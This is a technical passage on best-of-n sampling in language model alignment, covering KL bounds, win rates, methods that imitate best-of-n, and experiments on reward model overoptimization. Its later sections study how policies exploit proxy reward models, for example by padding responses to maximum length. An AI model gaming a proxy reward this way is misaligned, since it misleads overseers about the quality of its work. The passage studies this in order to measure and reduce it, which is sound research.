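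The log(1/p) bound depends on random tie-breaking. If the system always chose the shortest passing solution, length would act as a second reward, and the KL could exceed log(1/p). Coarse scores, such as grades from 1 to 10, fall between pass/fail and continuous rewards. With random tie-breaking, their KL also cannot exceed log(1/p), where p is now the probability of the highest possible grade.

Test problems usually have a wide range of pass rates, but the formula assigns every problem the same KL. The true KL is zero for problems the model always or never solves. As n grows, most of the average KL comes from problems the model rarely solves.

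### What the correction does to published plots

The correction moves the best-of-n points on a published plot to the left or leaves them in place. Their heights do not change, because experimenters measure the reward directly. Where the points move, best-of-n reaches the same reward at a lower KL. Beirami and colleagues therefore call the published best-of-n trade-off curves "conservative".

The correction does not move the curves for PPO and DPO, so earlier comparisons either understated best-of-n relative to trained policies or were unaffected. The correction widens best-of-n's lead in studies that found it ahead at equal KL, as Stiennon and colleagues did, and might change the order in studies that found a trained policy slightly ahead.

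The size of the shift depends on the task. For long free-form answers scored by a learned reward model, it is probably too small to see. For short factual answers, it can exceed a nat at moderate n. For pass/fail rewards, it can be even larger. On a problem with a 50% pass rate, the KL divergence of best-of-128 is about 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.86.

The correction has little effect on plots that show only best-of-n curves, such as those in which Coste and colleagues compare ensembles of reward models with single reward models. Horizontal position in these plots depends only on n, the number of samples, so comparisons at equal n remain valid even if the KL values are too high.

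Experimenters often sample at a temperature below 1, which can make the true KL of best-of-n larger than the formula's value. The formula gives the KL from the distribution that the samples came from, and a lower temperature changes that distribution by making likely tokens even more likely. Stiennon and colleagues drew their best-of-n samples at temperature 0.7. With n = 1 the formula gives a KL of zero, but a model at temperature 0.7 already differs from the same model at temperature 1. If the KL of the PPO policies on the same plot is measured from the model at temperature 1, the true best-of-n points could lie to the right of where the formula puts them. The upper bound applies to a comparison only if the best-of-n samples come from the reference distribution used for the trained policies.

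## How close best-of-n comes to the best possible frontier

Best-of-n is far easier to sample from than the tilted policy, but it usually gets less reward at the same KL. The gap depends mostly on how rewards are distributed under the reference policy. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for cases where no single response is likely, so that the analytic formula holds.

### Gaussian rewards

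When the reference policy's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best possible gain is σ·√(2·KL). Best-of-n gains the expected maximum of n draws from that curve, minus the curve's mean.

| n | KL (nats) | Gain of best-of-n | Best possible gain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03σ | 1.13σ | 91% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77σ | 1.92σ | 92% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51σ | 2.69σ | 93% |
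| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24σ | 3.44σ | 94% |

The share approaches 100% slowly as n grows, reaching about 96% at a million samples. Best-of-1,000 has a KL of 5.91 nats, while the tilted policy achieves the same reward at 5.25 nats.

Tilting only shifts the bell curve. Best-of-1,000 also narrows it, to a standard deviation of about 0.35σ, because the maximum of many draws varies less than a single draw. The narrowing increases the KL without raising the average reward.

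*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) offers a way to translate n into β. Under strong assumptions, best-of-n is approximately a tilted policy with

β = σ / ( √(2·log n) − (log log n + log 4π) / (2·√(2·log n)) ).

For n = 1,000 this gives 0.32σ. The tilted policy with the same average reward as best-of-1,000 has a β of 0.31σ, so the approximation is good for the average reward, but it doesn't capture the narrower spread of rewards under best-of-1,000.

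The Gaussian frontier is also the upper limit in Mroueh's bound for sub-Gaussian rewards, where σ now describes how quickly the tails thin out. Rewards with heavier tails can exceed it. If rewards follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail than a Gaussian, the frontier is KL = g − log(1 + g), where g is the gain in standard deviations. Best-of-n gets 68% of the gain possible at the same KL when n = 4, and 80% when n = 1,000. Because it uses only the order of the rewards, it cannot give an exceptionally good response the extra weight that tilting would.

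### Rewards for which best-of-n is optimal

For one kind of reward distribution, best-of-n loses nothing. It multiplies the probability of a response with rank u by n·u^(n−1), which is the same as

n · exp( (n−1) · log u ).

The best-of-n policy is the tilted policy for a reward of log u with β = 1/(n−1), so drawing more samples has the same effect as lowering β. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) derive this equivalence in *BOND*, with a correction for responses likely enough to come up twice.

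Best-of-n is therefore exactly optimal if the actual reward is a linear function of log u. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves that this is the only such case when independent samples always have different rewards. In this case, the rewards have a maximum b, and the probability of a reward below l is exp((l − b)/s) for some scale s. Most responses score close to the maximum, with a long tail of bad ones below.

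There is no reason to expect a learned reward model to produce this distribution, but the equivalence still shows what best-of-n implicitly optimizes. Moving from rank 0.01 to 0.02 adds as much to log u as moving from 0.5 to 1, so best-of-n puts great weight on avoiding bad responses. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes it less prone to reward hacking than methods that optimize the raw reward.

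### Win rate against the reference policy

By the definition of rank, a policy's win rate against the reference is the average rank of its responses. For best-of-n, the average is

∫₀¹ u · n·u^(n−1) du = n/(n+1).

Beirami and colleagues give a more intuitive argument. They imagine drawing n + 1 samples, giving n to best-of-n and one to the reference policy. Each sample is equally likely to be the best, so the reference policy wins with probability 1/(n + 1).

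For a real language model, n/(n+1) is an upper bound on the win rate, because best-of-n and the reference model can return the same response. If a tie counts as half a win and there are two equally likely answers, the win rate approaches 75%, not 100%, as n grows. In that limit, best-of-n always gives the better answer, but the reference model also gives it half of the time. In general, the win rate levels off at 1 − ε/2, where ε is the probability that the reference model gives the best response.

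Combining n/(n+1) with the analytic formula gives a curve that no longer mentions n. For a win rate W,

KL = log( W/(1−W) ) + 1/W − 2.

An 80% win rate, for example, corresponds to a KL of 0.64 nats. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that best-of-n never lies above this curve, even when some responses are likely. This is not obvious, because repeated responses reduce both the win rate and the KL. In the example with two answers, the win rate approaches 75% as the KL approaches 0.69 nats, whereas the curve reaches 75% at 0.43 nats.

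Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, worked out how much better any other policy could do. Maximizing the win rate at a given KL is the usual problem with the rank u in place of the reward. The solution is therefore a tilted policy that multiplies each response's probability by exp(c·u) and normalizes, where c is 1/β. Its coordinates are

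W = 1/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1/c,

KL = c·W − log( (e^c − 1)/c ).

The next table compares this optimum with best-of-n at the same KL.

| n | KL (nats) | Win rate of best-of-n | Best possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.12% | 94.13% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99.01% | 99.01% |

The gap is largest at n = 2, where it is still less than one percentage point. It shrinks quickly as n grows because nearly all the responses that best-of-n returns for large n have ranks u near 1. In that range log u is almost equal to u − 1, so optimizing log u is nearly the same as optimizing u.

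Gui and colleagues assume continuous rewards, which they consider a mild assumption when a prompt has many possible responses and none dominates. Their result also depends on using the same reward to select responses and judge wins. If that reward is only a proxy, best-of-n can be nearly optimal by the proxy and still do badly on the true reward. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a case where the proxy gives the same top score to a group of responses. No method that relies on the proxy can tell them apart, so a method loses a great deal of true reward if that reward is high only for the responses it picks least often. This applies to both the tilted policy and best-of-n.

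### Different policies with similar trade-offs

Two policies can be close together on a reward–KL plot and still behave differently. With only two possible answers there is little room for this, because the KL of a policy that favours the better answer determines how often it gives that answer. Beirami and colleagues therefore use three responses, with reference probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. If ties count as half a win, these responses beat the reference policy 15%, 60% and 95% of the time. (The paper lists 0.3 and 0.75 for the first two, but its own definition gives 0.15 and 0.6.)

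| Policy | Worst response | Middle response | Best response | KL (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0 | 50% |
| Best-of-4 | 0.8% | 64.8% | 34.4% | 0.445 | 71.7% |
| Highest win rate at the same KL | 4.1% | 55.2% | 40.8% | 0.445 | 72.4% |

The optimal policy returns the worst response five times as often as best-of-4 but compensates by returning the best one more often. A user who mainly wants to avoid the worst response would prefer best-of-4, although it is slightly lower on the plot.

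*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on such differences. If a policy has no more KL than the tilted policy and its average reward is lower by at most ε, its KL from the tilted policy is at most ε/β. In the example, ε is 0.0077 and β is 0.235, so the two policies are at most 0.033 nats apart. The limit is looser at high KL, where β is small. For Gaussian rewards, best-of-1,000 is 0.67 nats from the tilted policy with the same KL, even though it achieves 94% of that policy's reward gain.

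### Sampling until a threshold is met

Rewind-and-repeat, which samples until a response reaches a reward threshold, has a KL of log(1/p), where p is the share of the reference policy's responses that reach the threshold. The accepted responses have ranks spread evenly between 1 − p and 1, so the method's win rate is 1 − p/2.

At a KL divergence of 0.64 nats, p is 0.53 and rewind-and-repeat has a win rate of about 74%, compared with up to 80% for best-of-4. At 1.84 nats, its win rate is 92%, compared with 94% for best-of-16. Rewind-and-repeat does worse because it accepts a response that barely passes as readily as an excellent one, while best-of-n favours better responses even among those that would pass.

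Rewind-and-repeat is better than best-of-n when computation is the scarce resource. To win 80% of the time, it needs a threshold that 40% of responses reach, so it draws 2.5 samples on average, while best-of-4 always draws four. But rewind-and-repeat has a higher KL, 0.92 nats compared with 0.64 for best-of-4. For higher win rates, it needs about half as many samples as best-of-n and about 0.3 nats more KL. Beirami and colleagues leave open how to combine the two methods to get the best trade-off between computation, reward and KL.

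### Long responses

Yang and colleagues also asked whether best-of-n approaches the tilted policy when responses become very long. They assumed that the reference policy draws each token independently from the same distribution and that a response's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. For responses of m tokens, they set n = exp(m·δ), so that best-of-n has a KL of at most δ nats per token, and compared best-of-n with the tilted policy whose KL is exactly δ nats per token.

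Under these assumptions, the reward depends only on how often each token appears in the response. As m grows, the token frequencies under both policies converge to the same values. Their average rewards per token therefore converge too, and the KL between the two policies, divided by m, goes to zero.

Because the theorem divides the KL between the policies by the length m, the total KL can still grow, as long as it grows more slowly than m. In the Gaussian case, the KL from best-of-n to the tilted policy rises from 0.11 nats at n = 4 to 0.67 at n = 1,000. The number of samples also grows exponentially with length. Even at 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token response requires n to be about 22,000.

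*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* extends the theorem to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens, which is more realistic than the original assumption about the language model. It still makes a strong assumption about the reward, which must be a sum of local terms that each depend on two neighbouring contexts. A penalty for repetition can have this form, but a reward model that scores whether an answer's conclusion follows from its argument does not.

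Yang and colleagues supplemented their theorem with numerical tests on single draws from randomly generated distributions. With more than 1,000 possible outcomes, the KL between best-of-n and the tilted policy stayed within 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats. The first result may be largely due to the choice of reward, the logarithm of a random probability. If they generated these probabilities by normalizing uniform random numbers, a common method, the reward was almost exactly the log-rank reward for which best-of-n is optimal.

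Mroueh gives a bound for finite n. For rewards between −M and M and n = exp(Δ), where Δ is the KL of the tilted policy, the KL of best-of-n from the tilted policy is at most

√(2π) · (M/β) · (exp(2M/β) − 1) · exp(−Δ/2).

The last factor shrinks as Δ grows, but the exponential before it always outweighs it because Δ cannot exceed 2M/β. If the reward is the rank, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the bound at n = 4 is about 360,000 nats. The bound therefore does not show that best-of-n is close to optimal at practical sample sizes.

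### Soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson

Two variants of best-of-n come closer to a tilted policy. The first addresses cases where the size of the reward matters, not just its rank. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose reference probabilities are 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The middle response is only a little better than the worst, but best-of-4 raises its probability from 20% to 50%, for an average reward of 0.24 at a KL of 0.42 nats. At the same KL, the tilted policy leaves the middle response at about 19%, raises the best one to 34% and reaches an average reward of 0.32. Best-of-4 gets only about two thirds of the gain in reward possible at that KL. In the paper's plot, best-of-n stays well below the frontier until n is about 50.

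Soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n responses at random with weights proportional to exp(reward/β), approaches the tilted policy as n grows and β stays fixed. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a finite number of possible responses, the paper proves that

KL(tilted || soft best-of-n) ≤ sinh²( 1/(2β) ) / n.

The error is therefore of order 1/n, and a matching lower bound shows that no faster rate is possible in general. Best-of-n's expected reward falls short of the tilted policy's by a fraction that is also at most of order 1/n.

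The number of samples this requires depends heavily on β. About 140 samples are enough to guarantee an error below 0.01 nats at β = 0.5, but the bound requires about 550,000 at β = 0.1. The number grows because a smaller β concentrates the tilted policy on a few excellent responses, and soft best-of-n can only return responses it has drawn. The guarantee is strongest for small departures from the reference policy and isn't useful in the limit of small β, where the method becomes ordinary best-of-n.

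The second variant keeps the highest-reward response but makes the number of samples random. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call it Best-of-Poisson. The system draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one and runs best-of-n with that many samples. Averaging n·u^(n−1) over the random n gives the density

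(μ·u + 1) · exp( μ·(u − 1) ).

This is an exponential in u, like the win-rate optimum, except for the extra factor μ·u + 1. Khalaf and colleagues found numerically that Best-of-Poisson needs at most 0.007 nats more KL than the optimum at equal average reward. At a win rate of 80%, the KL is 0.617 nats for the optimum, 0.618 for Best-of-Poisson and 0.636 for best-of-4. Best-of-Poisson draws 4.7 samples on average at that win rate.

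This comparison assumes that rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. Khalaf and colleagues say that little generality is lost, since one can replace any reward by its rank. That replacement doesn't change what Best-of-Poisson returns, but it does change the tilted policy it is compared with. The result is again about win rate and does not extend to Gaussian or heavy-tailed rewards. Ordinary best-of-n is also within 0.024 nats of the optimum by the same measure, so Best-of-Poisson could improve on it only slightly. A more practical benefit is that μ can take any positive value, while best-of-n has no setting with a KL between 0 and 0.19 nats or between 0.19 and 0.43.

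### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Researchers have trained models to match the best-of-n distribution while drawing only one response per query instead of n. This moves computation from inference to training, but the trained model only approximates the distribution, so its reward and KL divergence may not fall on the best-of-n curve.

BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues, starts by drawing n responses to each training prompt from the reference policy and keeping the best and the worst. One part of its loss is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the best response. The other uses the known density of best-of-n, which implies how much the log-ratio between the best and the worst response should grow relative to the reference policy. On average, the increase should be

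(n−1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)),

or 18.1 nats for n = 8. The loss penalizes the squared difference from this target, so the experimenter does not have to choose a β. Neither part worked well alone. Fine-tuning on the best responses brought only marginal improvement. The log-ratio loss allowed the model to make both responses less likely, as long as the worst one fell further, and the freed probability tended to go to very long responses.

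Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN on dialogue and summarization with Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, using an off-the-shelf reward model as the ground truth. BoNBoN had a better trade-off between win rate and estimated KL than DPO and the related method IPO, including when those methods were trained on the same best and worst responses. In dialogue, its win rate with n = 8 was around 85%, a few points below the 88.9% that ideal best-of-8 would reach. DPO and IPO could match its win rate, but at settings that nearly doubled the average response length. The estimated KL poorly reflected these changes in length, so the models behaved more differently than the plot of win rate against KL suggests.

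BOND, the method of Sessa and colleagues, instead trains the model to match the best-of-n distribution by minimizing a weighted sum of the KLs in both directions. It minimizes one by imitating best-of-n samples and the other by reinforcement learning from an estimate of each response's rank. On a summarization task, training on both KLs brought the model close to the target in both directions, but training on either alone did not. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) pursues the same target using only the KL of the model from best-of-n.

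BOND avoids the need for a large n by repeating best-of-2. Applying best-of-2 to a best-of-2 policy gives best-of-4, so ten perfect rounds would give best-of-1,024. The practical version, J-BOND, updates its target gradually rather than in separate rounds. At each step, it trains the model toward the best-of-2 version of an anchor, a slowly updated average of the model's recent weights. It draws two responses from the anchor and one from the model, imitates the better anchor response, and penalizes the model's response by log 16 if it is worse than both. A response of median quality is worse than both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is log 2, the same as under a log-rank reward.

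Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND on Google's Gemma 7B with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO, at four values of β from 0.001 to 1. J-BOND reached a higher reward at the same KL than every REINFORCE run. Part of this advantage came from the training recipe rather than the best-of-n target. When the researchers updated the anchor every 50 steps instead of continuously, reward rose just as fast, but KL rose considerably faster.

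## PPO against best-of-n with a known gold reward, 2022

Best-of-n is close to optimal for the reward it selects by, but in practice that reward is only a proxy. Measuring how much real quality a method gains at each KL also requires a gold reward. In 2022, Gao and colleagues used one to compare best-of-n with PPO. Best-of-n gained more gold reward per nat of KL, but PPO reached a higher peak. They concluded that KL is a poor measure for comparing how much different methods have optimized.

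### A reward model in place of human judges

Gao and colleagues took the gold reward from a large reward model because collecting enough human judgments to measure it across many KL values and many reward models would have been too expensive. The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 models to follow instructions.

The reference policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. It wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model's scores determined which response was preferred. The researchers held back 10% of the resulting 100,000 synthetic comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized against each proxy with PPO or best-of-n and scored the results with the gold model.

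The researchers shifted all scores so that the reference policy's average score was zero, and scaled the gold reward to a variance of one. A gold reward of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the reference average. They calculated the KL of best-of-n with the analytic formula. They ran PPO without a KL penalty except in one set of experiments.

One prompt, used with a proxy of 12 million parameters, was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 samples was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a description of a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The proxy score rises with n, while the gold score falls and then rises. The curve becomes smooth only when scores are averaged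 over many prompts. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, so it is not a perfect substitute for a person.

The design leaves out some difficulties of real feedback. The synthetic labels always follow the gold score, whereas human judges often disagree. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models tend to resemble each other, so a proxy may track a gold model more closely than it would human preferences.

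### The two fitted laws

The researchers plotted gold reward against d = √KL. For small changes to a policy, KL grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves like a distance. The best possible gain for Gaussian rewards is also proportional to d. With R for the gain in gold reward, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d·(α − β·d)

PPO: R = d·(α − β·log d).

Each method has its own α and β, which depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the two forms empirically, by trying several and keeping the ones that fitted and extrapolated best.

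Gao and co-authors chose the best-of-n law after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the law predicted the new measurements well. For PPO, they fitted the law to the low-KL part of each curve and checked it against the rest. This is a weaker test than the best-of-n one, because they had seen such curves when they chose the law. In 2024, Rafailov and co-authors also fitted the PPO law to DPO.

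The laws determine where the gold reward peaks. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at

d = α/(2β), so KL = α²/(4β²) and R = α²/(4β).

The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), though a caption in the paper mistakenly gives this distance as the maximum score. The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, where KL is four times as large as at the peak.

For PPO, the slope is α − β·log d − β, which is zero at

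d = exp(α/β − 1), so KL = exp(2α/β − 2) and R = β·exp(α/β − 1).

PPO's gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL at which it peaks, so it declines more gradually than best-of-n's, even when KL is measured relative to PPO's later peak.

The following table illustrates how the two curves can compare, using made-up coefficients of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.36 and β = 0.12 for PPO.

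| KL (nats) | Gain of best-of-n | Gain of PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.80 (peak) | 0.55 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| 55 | out of reach | 0.89 (peak) |
| 200 | out of reach | 0.60 |
| 403 | out of reach | 0.00 |

Best-of-n needs about 150 samples per prompt to reach a KL of 4 nats and about 24 million to reach 16, so an experimenter would never see most of the decline in its gold reward. PPO can reach any KL in the table by training longer.

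The KL at which PPO's reward peaks is much harder to predict than the KL at which best-of-n's does, because it depends exponentially on α/β. If α/β were a sixth larger for both methods, the best-of-n peak would move from 4 to 5.4 nats and the PPO peak from 55 to 148 nats.

The PPO law also fails very close to the reference policy, where its slope becomes infinite. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which avoids this but extrapolated much worse. They also tried a power of d, but this needed an extra parameter, and the best fits had such a small exponent that the curve was almost the same as the logarithmic one.

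Neither law describes the proxy reward satisfactorily. It keeps rising, roughly in proportion to d, but both laws underestimated it at high KL.

### What α and β stand for

For best-of-n, α is the initial slope of gold reward against d. For PPO, α is the gain in gold reward at 1 nat, where log d is zero. In both laws, β determines how strongly the curve bends away from a straight line.

Gao and colleagues relate the two coefficients to different forms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The first form involves noise. Suppose that the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus an independent random error. Responses with a high proxy reward then tend to be both better than average and luckier than average. If both parts follow bell curves, the share of the proxy gain that is real is

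Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error)).

With equal variances, half of every gain in proxy reward is a gain in gold reward, and the other half is noise. The gold reward still rises whenever the proxy reward does, so this kind of noise can explain a low α but not a peak. For Gaussian rewards, α for best-of-n should be about 1.3 times the gold reward's standard deviation times the correlation between proxy and gold, because best-of-n reaches a little over 90% of the best possible gain.

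The second form occurs when optimization produces responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length. A policy can then write answers so long that extra length stops helping or even does harm, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues think this is the main cause of the decline in gold reward, and therefore of β.

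Their measurements mostly fit this picture. For both methods, β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, which they interpret as larger reward models being more robust. α also changed smoothly with proxy size for best-of-n, but a single α fitted all proxies for PPO. The constant α for PPO is hard to reconcile with α measuring noise, because a more accurate proxy should be less noisy whichever method optimizes it.

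More training data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but the researchers found no equally simple rule for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since proposed a law for preference data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not change the gold reward, while training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially.

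Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. Lambert lists larger policies as a possible remedy for overoptimization, on the grounds that they can gain reward with less KL. This experiment does not support that, although it compared only two sizes.

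### PPO spends more KL for the same gain

PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach a given gold reward, and far more before its gold reward peaked and began to fall.

Gao and colleagues attribute this to how the two methods move away from the reference policy. Best-of-n chooses among responses sampled from the reference policy, so its KL grows only with log n. Each PPO update starts from the previous update's policy, and without a KL penalty the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. One would expect this growth if successive updates push the policy in similar directions, because d, the square root of the KL, then increases in proportion to the number of steps.

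Each nat brings less reward partly because PPO could do little better than best-of-n on the proxy reward, since best-of-n is already close to the best possible frontier when proxy rewards are Gaussian. Fast growth in KL does not by itself explain the lower reward per nat.

PPO can also increase KL through changes unrelated to reward. If a policy always gives the same 100-token answer to a prompt, and the reference policy typically gives each token a probability of 37%, the KL is 100 nats whether the answer is good or bad. Without a KL penalty, nothing in PPO's objective discourages this loss of variety. Best-of-n draws new samples for every query, so at moderate n its answers to most open-ended prompts remain varied.

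Correcting the upward bias in the analytic formula would widen the gap between the methods, not close it.

Gao and colleagues concluded from this comparison that KL "should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between different optimization algorithms". They also argue that a large KL need not mean strong optimization, because some changes to a policy increase its KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward. They add that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while increasing KL only a little.

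They do not reject KL for comparisons within one method, where it gave smooth curves and peaks at consistent positions, as the experiment with two policy sizes showed. The finding that best-of-n got more gold reward per nat of KL also holds, since it concerns efficiency and not how much each method had optimized.

### The same policies plotted by proxy reward

Gao and colleagues also plotted gold reward against proxy reward, which both methods maximize. The PPO and best-of-n curves look much more alike on these axes. PPO's curve no longer extends far to the right, because KL that does not raise the proxy reward does not move a policy to the right.

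Early in training, a PPO policy has a lower gold reward than a best-of-n policy with the same proxy reward. Later the order reverses, and PPO peaks at a higher gold reward. Best-of-n is therefore the better choice for staying close to the reference policy. PPO might do better if a large KL is acceptable, but knowing when to stop training would require some measure of gold reward.

Proxy reward has its own limits as a horizontal axis. It works only for comparing policies that optimize the same reward model. Two policies could also reach the same proxy reward in different ways, one by exploiting the proxy's errors and the other by giving better answers. The gap in gold reward between PPO and best-of-n at equal proxy reward shows that the two methods differ in this way.

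### The KL penalty

In one set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied PPO's KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL, as theory predicts, because it pushes PPO to gain reward with less KL. But gold reward at a given KL did not measurably improve, so the gap between proxy and gold reward widened.

The policies followed the same curve of gold reward against KL whatever the KL penalty. A stronger penalty only made them stop earlier on that curve, so it had the same effect on gold reward as ending training sooner. The researchers therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments.

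They caution that this result could be especially sensitive to PPO's other settings, which they mostly left at their defaults. PPO also limits the size of each update, which indirectly slows the growth of KL from the reference policy. This limit appeared to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, but they could not explain why.

Lambert, by contrast, writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL but may require more training steps. If so, the penalty would improve the gold frontier. The single set of runs by Gao and colleagues cannot rule that out for other settings, but it shows that a better proxy frontier is not evidence of a better gold frontier.

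### Ensembles and fresh comparisons

Coste and colleagues used the same kind of plot in 2023 to test a remedy. They trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a constant λ times the variance of the scores.

Suppose five models give one response scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give another response 1.5. The first response has the higher mean (2 against 1.5) because of a single high score that may be a mistake. The second response has the higher minimum (1.5 against 1), and it also scores higher under the variance penalty with λ = 0.5 (1.5 against 0).

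The experiment repeated Gao and colleagues' design with openly available models. The policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. The researchers also ran versions with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among human judges.

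For best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter proxies, all three ensembles raised the final gold reward above that of the average single model, by about 30% without label noise and about 75% with it. The gold reward did not fall under the two cautious combinations, but it fell under the mean when the labels were noisy.

PPO exploited the reward models more than best-of-n did. Without a KL penalty, the cautious ensembles reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 prevented it with almost no loss of reward. Preventing it with a single reward model required a penalty of 0.2, which also reduced the gold reward considerably. Disagreement within the ensemble may explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance of the five scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximized their mean, but only by about 20% when PPO maximized the score with the variance penalty.

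The study also reproduced the rise and fall of gold reward for both methods. For best-of-n, however, Coste and colleagues found overoptimization difficult to observe without label noise, even with up to 12,500 samples. They found that a reward model's accuracy on held-out data did not predict how well it withstood optimization. Among five reward models that differed only in their random seed, optimizing against the one with the highest validation loss did not cause overoptimization, while optimizing against some with lower losses did. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust.

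The KL values for Coste and colleagues' PPO policies are less certain than the rewards. They used the k2 estimator, half the squared log-ratio, which overstates large KLs. If they applied it to whole responses, an estimate of 150 nats would mean a true KL of at most about 17 nats, since the average of a square is never less than the square of the average. Summing per-token estimates would distort the KL less. Conclusions about which ensemble reached a higher final reward do not depend on the KL values.

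A later experiment gives some reason for caution about ensembles. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), both ordinary PPO and PPO with the variance penalty pushed responses toward the maximum permitted length, a common sign that a policy is exploiting its reward model. PPO trained on the ensemble's lowest score produced shorter responses.

Collecting new comparisons is another remedy. Gao and colleagues used their PPO law to estimate its value. Suppose that training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round, and that α and β stay the same. Each round gains (d/k)·(α − β·log(d/k)), so all k rounds together gain

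d·(α − β·log d + β·log k).

Retraining therefore adds β·d·log k to the gold reward. Under this formula, every extra round increases the gold reward further, although Gao and colleagues expected the formula to break down when the rounds become too short. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds with a gold reward model. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, but improvements began to level off after three rounds.

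### Results with newer models

The closest recent counterpart to the 2022 experiment is *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026). Its policies and proxies came from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 families and had 1 to 2 billion parameters. The gold reward was the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. The experiment replaced PPO with RLOO, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with those of other samples for the same prompt instead of with a value function's estimate.

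Best-of-n showed no decline in gold reward up to n = 256, where the KL divergence is at most about 4.5 nats. This is compatible with the earlier results, since Coste and colleagues had trouble finding a decline even at much larger n. At the sample sizes people normally use, overoptimization by best-of-n may often be too weak to detect.

Under reinforcement learning, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward levelled off, without the collapse seen in the 2022 plots. By the end of training, the policies were 112 to 261 nats from the reference, and the gold reward had fallen at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to their KL penalty of 0.005. In single runs with other penalties, the fall was 0.067 at a penalty of 0.001 and at most 0.007 at penalties of 0.01 and 0.05. These runs compare policies after equal training rather than at equal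 KL, so they would also fit Gao and colleagues' view that a penalty acts like early stopping.

Wang and colleagues also compared the methods at 4 nats by the share of the gain in proxy reward that was not matched by a gain in gold reward. The table covers the four pairings of Qwen and Llama models. A negative share means the gold reward rose more than the proxy reward.

| Policy and proxy | Unmatched share, reinforcement learning | Unmatched share, best-of-n |
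|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy, Qwen proxy | 14% | 24% |
| Qwen policy, Llama proxy | −14% | 28% |
| Llama policy, Qwen proxy | 45% | 37% |
| Llama policy, Llama proxy | 17% | 34% |

At a KL of 4 nats, reinforcement learning had the smaller share in three of the four pairings. Gao and colleagues found a larger early gap for PPO, but they compared policies at equal proxy reward, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. At 4 nats, best-of-n is near the end of its range, while reinforcement learning has barely begun training. Reinforcement learning's share grew with more training, reaching 41% to 66% by the end of the runs.

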